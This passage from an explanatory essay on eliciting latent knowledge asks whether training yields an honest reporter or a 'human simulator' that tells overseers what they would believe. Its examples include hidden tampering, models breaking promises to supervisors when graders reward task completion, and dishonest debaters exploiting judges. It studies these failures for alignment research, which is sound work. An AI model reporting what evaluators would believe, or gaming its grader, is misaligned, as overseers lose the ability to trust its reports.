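P(Xᵢ | F, Xⱼ) ≈ P(Xᵢ | F).

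Once you know F, seeing one frame gives you almost no more information about another. F includes a tiny flaw in the diamond that shows up in hundreds of frames, but not a detail that appears only in frames 192 and 193.

Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, and the diamond on the screen lacks the flaw. The predictor's probabilities reflect this, so under them a flaw in the early frames is no evidence of a flaw in the later ones. The early and late diamonds are then separate abstractions, and someone who could calculate F might discover the swap without asking a reporter.

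Wentworth acknowledged that the calculation would give one summary with the diamond, the walls and the lighting all mixed together, and that he had not yet worked out the mathematics for separating them. The method also depends on the fake being imperfect. A deeper problem is that an efficient predictor might never compute what happens behind the screen, because it only has to forecast what the screen will show. A translator would then have no finished answer to look up. Wentworth suggested that people might still be able to simulate the scene themselves, using what the predictor has learned about how objects move.

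Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not favour the translator. A summary of what a person would believe after watching a video is also useful, especially to a system that learned from human writing. A predictor could contain both concepts, and correct labels on easy scenes would fit either.

### Starting with AIs that people can check

A more modest case for optimism doesn't depend on honesty generalizing very far. Developers would train only AIs weak enough for people to check, using methods that break a task into pieces a person can judge. They might also inspect these AIs' internals for signs of deceptive alignment. The AIs would then help solve the problem for stronger systems. Adrià Garriga-Alonso proposed something similar in November 2025 in *Alignment will happen by default*, where each aligned model helps supervise and align the next.

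This plan needs enough time between AIs that people can check and AIs that they can't. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has a replacement. The helpers also have to be honest about alignment research, which is hard to check. A helper that is a human simulator will tell its overseers that a flawed safety method works if they would miss the flaw.

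### Selecting an honest character

In the arguments so far, training has to build the reporter. A newer argument starts from how developers make chatbots. They first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. To predict what people write, the model has to learn the ways many different people think and talk, including honest experts and liars. Later training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant.

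Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an Anthropic post, propose that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model can already play. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) likewise argues that post-training works because pretraining already supplied a sense of how to behave. Garriga-Alonso goes further and thinks that models learn during pretraining what is good and bad, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good.

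*The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep its system prompt secret. The developer could train it to answer "I do not have a system prompt" or to say that it can't disclose the prompt. Both answers keep the secret, but only a character willing to lie would give the first. Training on that answer may therefore make the chatbot more willing to lie about other things.

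This could break the tie between the two reporters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining favours a character who reports what they know over one who reports what the evaluator would believe, by odds of 3 to 1. A thousand correct answers about easy scenes leave the odds unchanged, because both characters would have given all of them. Now add three examples in which the assistant admits its own mistake. If the first character would do this 90% of the time and the second 30%, each example triples the odds, so the three together raise them to 81 to 1. This makes honesty about hidden thefts more likely, even though none of the examples involved one.

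However, an honest character isn't necessarily a direct translator. An honest security guard who watches the faked footage will sincerely say that the diamond is safe, and a model that plays this guard is a human simulator. To answer correctly, the model has to play an honest character who knows what the predictor knows. Marks and colleagues do allow for characters who know more than any person in the training text. For instance, *The persona selection model* says that assistants can use Anthropic's special format for operating software tools because the model has learned that its character knows the format. But training on easy scenes doesn't teach the model that its character knows about hidden tampering, because an ordinary person could have answered every question about those scenes.

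Some evidence suggests that good character traits spread from one subject to another. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In 5% of the training data, the model was rewarded for showing traits such as truthfulness in conversations. It did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model trained with the same computing power on standard data alone, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and of cheating at coding. These results are encouraging for the honest-character view, but they are weaker evidence about the two reporters, since an answer that fooled a grader would also have been rewarded.

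It is less clear how well a character learned from text survives further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, cites evidence that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. The same team found that adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training text led to better-behaved assistants. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this on a model similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, then trained both to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On realistic chat and agent tests, the two copies mostly scored about the same. OpenAI added the documents after pretraining, though, and adding them earlier might work better.

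Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a more direct problem. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The two copies of the early version behaved much alike, but in the late version, what the model had learned about the grader had a far larger effect on whether it kept its promise.

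That is closer to the instrumental policy than to a settled honest character. The run didn't include the training developers use to make assistants honest, so it isn't evidence that released assistants behave this way. But the run shows that a model can become more sensitive to its grader during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues themselves expect that much larger amounts of post-training could make models less like the characters they learned from text.

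*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) raises an objection that would hold even if the persona theory is right about today's models. Human text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate how its character would behave, and might do so badly. One commenter replied that the traits developers reinforce would probably persist as the model grew more capable. Another suggested that developers pursue the more modest goal of honest, human-level AI safety researchers instead of trying to align a superintelligence directly.

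## The case that training produces the human simulator

Optimists expect the direct translator partly because it looks like less work than simulating a person. Researchers who fear the human simulator have tried to check this by counting bits. In the simplest version of the count, training settles on whichever reporter has the lower total of

(bits needed to describe the reporter) + (bits lost on the labels).

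A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. If a reporter takes 1,000 bits to describe, a training method that prefers simple solutions gives it a starting probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and each extra bit halves that probability. A reporter that assigns probability p to a label loses −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at 100%.

Gradient descent doesn't literally add up these bits. *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML*, a 2022 explanation of one of Christiano's proposals, describes training as drawing models at random, with simpler ones more likely, until one fits the data. Its author admits that this description is imperfect.

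There are three reasons to expect training to produce the human simulator. Mistaken labels increase an honest reporter's training loss. If the predictor already models people, the simulator can reuse that model and needs only a short description. And if the AI's concepts differ greatly from human ones, an honest reporter may need a long description to translate between them. The last two reasons would favour the simulator even if every label were correct.

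### Mistaken labels

The two reporters fit the training labels equally well until a label is mistaken. The simulator then reproduces the mistake, while an honest reporter that has the right answer is penalized for giving it. As Christiano and colleagues note, the simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels, because people produced them.

An invented example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the training method initially favours the direct translator by 100 bits, or odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The developers collect a million labels, but a few of the scenes fool the evaluators. In each of those scenes, the direct translator assigns the mistaken label a probability of 1% and loses −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. The simulator predicts the mistake and loses almost nothing. After 15 mistakes, the direct translator has lost 99.7 bits, just less than its initial advantage. A sixteenth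 mistake raises the loss to 106.3 bits, so training favours the simulator even though only 0.0016% of the labels are wrong.

The 1% figure is generous to the honest reporter. If it hedged that much on every question, it would also lose 0.0145 bits on each correct label, or about 14,500 bits over the whole training set. To avoid this it would have to be surer of its answers, and then each mistaken label would cost it more than 6.6 bits. (It could hedge only where evaluators are likely to slip, but then it would be partly simulating them.)

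A labelling mistake favours the simulator only if the AI knows the right answer and can predict the mistake. If an evaluator presses the wrong button at random, the simulator can't predict it and loses bits too. Christiano gave the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is hidden from view, then misses it again when checking the video more carefully. If the AI doesn't know about the chair either, both reporters give the same wrong number and the label does no harm. The label starts to favour the simulator once the AI knows that the chair is there and that people will miss it. So the same labels can become more harmful as AIs get better at understanding both rooms and people.

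Christiano and colleagues had several ideas for coping with this, one of which is to stop requiring an exact match. People describe the same scene in different words, so a reporter that has to reproduce their labels gains from predicting the wording, even when nobody has made a mistake. They suggest generating an alternative to each answer and giving the answer a loss of 1 if an evaluator finds it unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is then penalized only when the evaluator is confident of something false.

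This doesn't work well for answers that are probabilities. If the diamond stays put, a reporter that gave that outcome a 10% chance may just have been unlucky, so its answer isn't unambiguously worse than an answer of 90%. The proposed solution is to draw one definite course of events at a time from the predictor's distribution and ask the reporter what happens in it.

Another idea is to train an AI critic to point out ways the evaluator might be wrong. The evaluator can then decline to judge, which is fine as long as enough confident judgments remain. Christiano and colleagues aim for an error rate of around one in a billion, or as low as necessary, and don't think this level of confidence is extraordinary when a critic is pointing out possible mistakes. They also expect the critic's job to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what happened and what people will conclude.

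But a critic that reliably raises the right doubts is already reporting some of what it knows. The critic has an easier task than the reporter, because it only has to make the evaluator unsure, not establish what happened. However, a capable critic might be able to make people unsure about anything. To prevent this, the ELK report relies on methods such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, but it doesn't work out the details.

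Checking every label carefully enough to leave only one error in a billion could be very expensive. A cheaper approach is to look for the few labels that matter most. If developers keep some scenes out of training on which the two reporters would disagree, they can calculate which training examples do most to push the reporter's answers on those scenes towards the simulator's, and recheck or discard those examples. They could also use training methods that need less data. If 10,000 examples are enough, they can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. However, some ways of saving data, such as letting the reporter share parts of the predictor, might themselves favour the simulator.

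Christiano and colleagues call the amount of error that training can tolerate the "margin of error". In the invented example it was 15 mistakes. They set label errors aside because a method biased towards honesty should survive a few of them, but this assumes that the bias exists. If neither reporter has an initial advantage, a single foreseeable mistake is enough for training to favour the simulator. If the simulator is easier to describe, training favours it even when every label is correct.

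### Reusing the predictor's model of people

A reporter that imitates human answers can reuse the predictor's model of people. It only has to locate the part of the predictor's world model that represents the answer someone will enter into the training set. An honest reporter needs rules, possibly a great many, that connect natural language to whatever the predictor uses in place of human concepts.

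Christiano illustrated the difference with round numbers in 2021. Describing the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion. A head that answers honestly adds 10,000 bits, and an instrumental head, which predicts the training answers, adds 1,000. Both models include the same N bits, so the instrumental model is 9,000 bits shorter. That difference is less than a hundred-millionth of the whole description, but it makes the instrumental model 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely at the start. Correct labels don't reduce this advantage, because both heads predict them.

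Christiano thought the honest model encoded the same information twice. Its world model contains people who know what "diamond" means, and its honest head specifies the meaning again. He proposed describing the language first, then using that description to describe the people in fewer bits.

His proposal gives the model both heads and builds it in two stages. The first stage fixes the two heads and half of the world model, but leaves out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model and accepts only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions whose labels the developers trust.

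This condition saves bits because it leaves fewer models to choose from. Suppose there are 1,024 possible models of a person, so picking one takes 10 bits. If only one in eight uses words the way the honest head does, the condition leaves 128, and picking one of those takes 7 bits. In Christiano's illustration, only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people uses language correctly, so the condition saves 10,000 bits and the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000. The two stages together take N + 1,000 bits, the same as the instrumental model.

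The proposal therefore produces a tie at best. To break it, Christiano added a more careful labelling process that would catch some mistakes in the ordinary labels. A head that predicts ordinary labels then no longer fits all the data, and he supposed that a head that predicts careful labels would take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. Under these assumptions, which Christiano called "somewhat-heroic", an honest head paired with a head that predicts ordinary labels still takes N + 1,000 bits, while two heads that both predict careful labels take N + 2,000.

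In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger (2021) worked through the proposal with Christiano and first asked whether it was solving a real problem. A world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about how they use language. If an honest head could reuse this information, it might not need the extra 9,000 bits. Hubinger thought this very plausible, but could imagine two ways for it to fail. The predictor might model people at the level of individual neurons, with no easy way to extract what their words mean. Or it might model how people reason in words, including their mistakes. The simplest way to reuse that model would copy the mistakes, and the "honest" head would give the same answers as the imitator.

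Hubinger then looked for ways to beat the two-stage method. Its general weakness, as *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* explains, is that an instrumental model can also save bits by using a condition of its own, if that condition takes few bits to state and very few world models satisfy it. For example, the condition could require one part of each training input to predict the rest. This may determine most of the world model, including how people use language, so that an honest model using the same condition would gain almost nothing more by making its heads agree.

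Requiring the heads to agree on all possible inputs, not just the training data, might remove this loophole. But nobody can answer every possible question correctly, so the requirement has to exempt questions that the person in the world model wouldn't understand. The model can then avoid the requirement entirely by filling in a person who understands nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to that version of the method.

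The failure of one remedy doesn't show that training will produce the simulator. The simulator's 9,000-bit advantage was only an illustration, and it assumes that an honest head can't reuse what the world model contains about language. Reuse is a good reason not to assume that honesty is simpler, but I don't think it supports a stronger conclusion.

By the end of 2021, reuse of the predictor's model of people had become a side issue, because a reporter can also build its own. Christiano and colleagues thought reuse was almost inevitable if developers trained the predictor and reporter together, but they expected a simulator that builds its own model to be harder to rule out. They also doubted that a model of people inside the predictor would help the translator. The translator and the simulator each fully describe how people answer questions, so each can save the same number of bits on describing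 the people in the predictor, and the gap between the two reporters doesn't change.

### When translation outgrows the human model

A simulator that can't reuse an existing model of people has to include its own, which should make it longer than the translator. Developers could try to exploit this difference with a regularizer that penalizes complexity, such as a penalty on large weights. They could also train a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of its model of a person.

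Christiano and colleagues reject this remedy because the translator can grow with the predictor while the simulator stays the same size, and there is no obvious limit to how long the translator can get. They imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor thinks in terms of solid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step puts another layer between the predictor's variables and the human concept of a person. With invented lengths, the comparison might look like this:

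| Predictor's terms | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 2,000 bits | 50,000 bits | translator |
| Molecules | 20,000 bits | 50,000 bits | translator |
| Atoms | 60,000 bits | 50,000 bits | simulator |
| Fields | 200,000 bits | 50,000 bits | simulator |

In the last two rows, a simplicity penalty does harm because it breaks a tie on the training data in favor of the simulator, and a stronger penalty strengthens that preference. These are cases of ontology mismatch, in which the AI models the world in terms that do not match human concepts.

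Christiano had earlier given a reason to expect the simulator to be short. In the notation for the two reporters, the translator needs the correspondence c, while the simulator needs the human's beliefs P and the rule O for what a person would observe. People arrive at their beliefs partly by looking for simple explanations that predict well, so P may have a short description. There is no similar reason for c to be short, because it connects two models that developed separately. But you can work out most of P from the predictor's model and c, so some of the bits used to specify c also help specify P. Christiano said he wasn't very confident in the argument and that c might turn out to be simple.

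### Counting cells in the Game of Life

The Game of Life makes the comparison more exact, because both reporters are short programs whose parts can be measured. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, gives an early version that the ELK report replaced. The humans in it live inside the Game of Life and see only the number of live cells in each ten-million-by-ten-million square. They know about still life, which doesn't change, "soup", which changes unpredictably, and gliders, which move diagonally.

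Suppose some soup regulates itself so that its cell counts stay constant. The inhabitants and the simulator would call it still life, while the translator would call it soup. In the post's story, the inhabitants build thick walls of still life to protect an important glider. An adversary turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup, which can knock the glider off course. Anyone relying on the simulator would believe the wall was intact.

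Christiano and colleagues used a similar world to compare the lengths of the two programs. Its inhabitants recognise several kinds of object by size and behaviour. One kind has 13 cells, moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2, and comes out of an active region on 0.1% of steps. The simulator needs only rules like these and a way to infer objects from cell counts, while the translator needs the exact pattern of live and dead cells that makes up each object.

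For small objects the patterns are short. A five-cell glider fits in a three-by-three square, so nine bits are enough to write it down. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the inhabitants' everyday objects each fill a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Writing down one such pattern cell by cell takes a million bits. The rule for the same object still gives its size, speed, direction and frequency. The size takes about 20 bits, and the whole rule might take 100. In general, the pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the rules grow more slowly. For large enough objects the translator is therefore the longer program, even though the predictor itself may need little more than the three rules of the game. (Christiano and colleagues make a parallel argument about computing time.)

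The million bits are an upper limit, because a pattern with repeated parts has a shorter description. The translator might also identify an object by what it does, for example as whichever cell pattern moves at speed 2 and comes out of active regions at the right rate. Christiano and colleagues consider something like this for diamonds, which a reporter could identify as whatever arrangement of particles is rare, hard, sparkly and present in the earth's mantle. But a search for anything matching such facts may return "whatever people would believe is a diamond", which is the definition a human simulator would use.

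### How far a possible failure is from a likely one

Christiano and colleagues didn't expect real AIs to think in terms of fundamental fields, and they noted that the physical world is finitely complex, so the layers can't continue forever. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which a network predicts well using patterns that nobody has words for. They saw some sign of this in the language models of 2021, whose inner workings were partly recognizable and partly not. But they thought those models might mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't yet found. They were unsure whether such mismatches made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

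Under their worst-case standard, a plausible mismatch was still enough to reject a training strategy. Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent. Neither the counterexample nor the theorem gives a probability that training will produce a simulator. Christiano feared that it would, and in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* he gave this fear as a large part of why he had avoided the simple approach. But he also wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

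The bit counts would be evidence that this failure is likely, rather than just possible, only if they described real networks, and nobody has measured them. They also depend on how we define simplicity. Hubinger notes that Christiano's calculation favours models that spread their work evenly over all their parameters, that other reasonable measures of simplicity don't, and that it is unclear which measure resembles what neural networks do. Even if the counts are right, the crossover might come late. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that works for a clean Bayes net of up to a billion parameters might keep working for a realistic, messy AI of up to a trillion, because most of the AI's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

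Mistaken labels come closest to supporting a prediction, because real training sets contain them and their effect builds up. Suppose one label in 100,000 is a mistake that the AI can foresee, and each mistake puts an honest reporter at a 6.6-bit disadvantage. The mistakes then cancel a 100-bit bias towards honesty after about 1.5 million labels, and a 9,000-bit bias after about 136 million. More data of the same quality increases the disadvantage. The prediction still assumes that developers reward exact matches, leave the mistakes in, and train for long enough that a few bits decide the outcome. Developers can also reduce this problem by rechecking labels, but they have no comparable way to shorten the translation between a network's concepts and their own.

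## Can better labels tell the two reporters apart?

Rechecking labels removes mistakes, but correct labels on easy scenes still fit both reporters. To separate them, developers need scenes that would fool a person watching the footage, and another way of knowing what really happened. A human simulator would then give wrong answers in training, and gradient descent would move away from it. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways to build such a dataset and found a counterexample to each.

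### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a world where it might fail, including how the predictor reasons and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder can then ask for details to try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If it is, the breaker needs a new story, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. The baseline strategy failed this way, with the human simulator as the bad reporter.

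In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano argued that rejecting a strategy for a single plausible failure could make research easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can work with very simple cases. A strategy that survived would also not depend on guesses about what future networks learn. He put the chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious misalignment at 25–50%. He thought a failed search would probably identify simple cases that show why the problem is hard.

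Some critics think the game leads researchers to treat every speculative danger as real. After a few rounds, researchers may be designing contorted methods for problems that will never arise, when a simple method would have worked. These critics would rather run experiments to find out when training makes a model predict its evaluators.

The rules allow a builder to answer with an experiment. People still disagree about how much we can learn about far more capable models from experiments on current ones. Christiano wanted theory and experiments to proceed together, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that only the experiments would matter.

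### Labels from the person who planned the trick

In the first strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose a person could find a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera by searching. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer says the diamond is safe, which contradicts the operator's label. If observers check three vulnerabilities at random, they miss the one the operator used 97% of the time, so even a few dozen such scenes would strongly favour the direct translator.

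The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person. The operator's plan used only ideas that people can follow, so an observer who checked all hundred vulnerabilities would find number 9. The bad reporter does the same, using human concepts to draw the best conclusions it can from the footage and the actions.

This reporter can still miss a trick, but Christiano and colleagues expect that to happen only when the predictor misses it too. If the predictor forecasts normal footage because it has detected vulnerability 9, the reporter should be able to detect it as well. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator also gives a wrong answer, so no training scene is left that favours the translator. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches the speaker's own beliefs. In these terms, the labels reward truthful answers,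 but the translator's answers are only guaranteed to be honest.

The two reporters start to give different answers later, when a stronger AI finds an attack that no operator could have planned. For example, it might corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in transistors that nobody understands, under conditions that look harmless. The translator reports the tampering, but the simulator doesn't. Asking what the operator would say doesn't help either, because a person who carried out this attack would probably have done so by accident and been as surprised as anyone watching.

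### Labels from people with AI assistants

In the second strategy, AI assistants teach people about things like the transistor effect by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. An operator who has learned from the assistants can plan and label subtler tampering, so a reporter limited to the old human concepts now gets some training scenes wrong.

The assistants could themselves be misaligned. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for avoiding this. Roughly, they train AIs only on tasks that people can keep breaking down until the pieces are easy enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods work and that the assistants explain their findings honestly, but they still find a counterexample, which concerns the resources required.

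Gradient descent only has to improve the predictor's forecasts, while science builds knowledge that people can explain to one another. Either process may need far fewer resources than the other to acquire a given piece of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could take far more resources to train.

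They also want any solution to add only a little to the cost of the AI, since developers may otherwise skip it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor costs $1 billion to train and its developers will pay another $100 million for honesty. If assistants would need $20 billion to explain everything the predictor has learned, people will understand only part of it. A reporter that simulates people with that partial understanding fits every label but fails when the AI running the vault uses knowledge that would have cost too much to explain.

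Christiano and colleagues call this gap in efficiency plausible but haven't shown that it exists. The builder could still win by arguing that groups of people with assistants can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently.

### Adopting the best model outright

The third strategy, imitative generalization, tries to avoid the cost of explaining. A search considers many possible changes to the human net. For each change, a trained function estimates what a person with AI assistants would predict after adopting it. The search picks the change with the highest value of

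(accuracy of the person's predictions) − (penalty for how improbable the person finds the change).

Ideally, people would learn how transistors behave without changing what they mean by "diamond" and "robber". They could then plan tampering that uses this knowledge and label it correctly.

The best-predicting net might not contain diamonds at all, which is an extreme case of ontology mismatch. In Christiano's earlier version of this story, a model of atoms can predict every pixel of the video. Suppose adopting its rules carries a penalty of 1,000 bits and improves the predictions by a million bits. Another rule defining which arrangements of atoms are diamonds would add 5,000 bits to the penalty and improve nothing, because the model already predicts the video without it. The search leaves that rule out, so people can't use the new model to label anything about diamonds. The net could also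 keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

Christiano himself found a contradiction in this story, because a computer can't run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes that computer. He concluded that the problem remains if the AI uses unfamiliar concepts for only part of the world.

People might still learn to read such a model. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with a computer powerful enough to run it. Discovering the program's rules might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching them to ordinary objects might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone saw it. But they couldn't say how people would recognize the right match in an arbitrary model. Without a way to recognize it, a search for a reporter that fits the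 labels may find the human simulator again.

### What a better evaluator changes

| Source of the labels | Bad reporter that fits them | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Simulates the observer | Tricks the observer overlooks |
| Operator who planned the trick | Makes the best inference with human concepts | Tricks that use facts no person knows |
| Operator with AI assistants | Makes the best inference with concepts the assistants could afford to teach | Tricks that use knowledge too costly to explain |
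| Person who adopts the best-predicting model | Makes the best inference with the concepts that person can still use | Tricks involving concepts that the new model drops or changes |

Each improvement forces the simulator to copy someone better informed, so it fails less often. This may be enough if the AI never learns anything its evaluators can't. But if any workable trick is still beyond their understanding, the vault's search may find it. The remaining failures are also harder to discover, because even the best available evaluator would miss the facts involved. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would have to be combined with something that favours the translator when both reporters fit the labels.

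*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to extend the series beyond any evaluator who exists. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, states that quality in the input, and aims to draw on the model's own idea of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. Training on weaker evaluators is consistent with two versions of that ideal. One is someone who knows everything the model knows and would lead the model to answer honestly. The other is the most careful person imaginable, who is still limited to human concepts.

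### Separating claims from facts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. When a text contains a claim X, the system would learn from the fact that someone wrote X, which holds even if X is false. It would treat "X is true" as a separate, unobserved statement that may help explain why the person wrote X, alongside other explanations such as the writer's intentions.

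Suppose a guard writes that the diamond is on its pedestal. Guards write this 99% of the time, whether the diamond is there or a thief has left a perfect fake. The system therefore can't use the report to tell the two cases apart and has to rely on other evidence, such as the shorted wire. The owner could ask separately how likely a guard is to say the diamond is there and how likely it is to be there, and might get answers of 99% and 2%. A human simulator would answer 99% to both.

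In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training data that records direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts, and nearly everything else as statements attributed to whoever made them. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that would account for the data. Whenever someone wrote X, these proposed statements must include "X is true". *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, argues that this training gives the system no incentive to tell users what they want to hear. This argument addresses flattery well, but a human simulator can arise without any such incentive.

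The original counterexample still applies unless the system learns to use "X is true" to mean that X is true. People write X because they believe it, and their belief is a more direct cause of the sentence than the truth is, as in Yudkowsky's strawberry example. The system could therefore use "X is true" to mean that a well-informed person would believe X. The verified facts don't rule this out, because people were able to verify all of them. Bengio and colleagues assume that truth will usually be the better explanation because one fact can account for many sources at once, and they say this assumption needs testing. A mistake that everyone shares can do the same, and hidden tampering produces that kind of mistake.

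A more modest version of the proposal requires the system to be right only when it is confident. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes a system that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". At worst, he argues, it would report only what people could deduce and answer "unknown" to everything else. With enough data and computing power, users could trust its confident answers. This would be enough for the vault, because the owner could reject any plan for which the diamond's safety is unknown. But the system has to learn what people could prove, not what they would feel sure of, because a simulator of confident people would answer "true" to "the diamond is safe" when the diamond was gone.

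Bengio acknowledges that the meanings of the unobserved statements might drift during training. He suggests checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model would give. This could reveal strange uses of words, but the ordinary model might have the relevant human blind spots too.

The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

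probability ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with similar loss, and C is how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors about risk. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The human simulator is a difficult case for this argument because one simple rule, answering as a person would, produces coordinated errors about every hidden danger, and training might favour that rule for its simplicity. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they haven't fully solved ELK, but argue their safety guarantees don't require a full solution.

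### What debate can guarantee

In a debate, two AIs narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller claims until a human judge can settle one directly. A judge who couldn't review a large program might still be able to check which version of a software library it uses.

A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so difficult that the opponent can't find the flaw, even when both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by changing the debaters' roles. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Bob wins if Alice can't show that his probabilities are wrong, so he doesn't have to find the flaw.

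They prove that an honest Bob can win on average with effort comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly affect the conclusion. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. (A 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it covers each question and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error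 would overturn her conclusion, and Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

Suppose the debate continues through three levels like this, with 99 parts at each. Checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, human judgments. Each time they run the debate, Bob's random choices have at least a (1/4)³, or one in 64, chance of exposing the lie. About 293 runs, each ending in one human judgment, give a 99% chance of catching it.

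In the vault example, Alice might argue that the diamond is safe because nobody used any of the hundred vulnerabilities. This argument is sensitive because being wrong about even one vulnerability would overturn the conclusion. Under the restriction on sensitive arguments, she may therefore need a different argument even when she is right.

These guarantees don't remove the counterexample to AI assistance. Both papers model human judgment as an oracle that debaters can consult but whose workings the protocol can't use, and they measure correctness against the oracle's answers. Suppose the deciding question in a debate about the vault is whether the camera's memory is intact. A judge who can't recognize the transistor effect says yes, and the honest debater loses. Debate can then train a reporter to say what a person would conclude after an excellent debate. Li and colleagues prove that no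 protocol that treats human judgment this way can do substantially better than theirs, so further progress will require assumptions about how people judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Diverse juries may reduce this risk. In the vault example, a diverse jury would help if at least one juror understood the transistor effect, but not if none did.

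In experiments with a weaker AI as judge, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate kept the judge's performance stable. Its authors still expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Convincing the judge of a correct solution seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) limits its argument to low-stakes uses, where a system that is right most of the time can't cause unacceptable harm. The SmartVault doesn't meet that condition, because one wrong "yes" is enough to lose the diamond.

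## Can penalties on how a reporter works favour honesty?

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so no rule that scores those answers one at a time can favour either. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 announcement of a contest for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, therefore doubted that better data would be enough. It suggested that developers would probably have to "open up the black box" and add a term to the loss that depends on how the reporter works inside.

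Such a term is a regularizer. Training then minimizes

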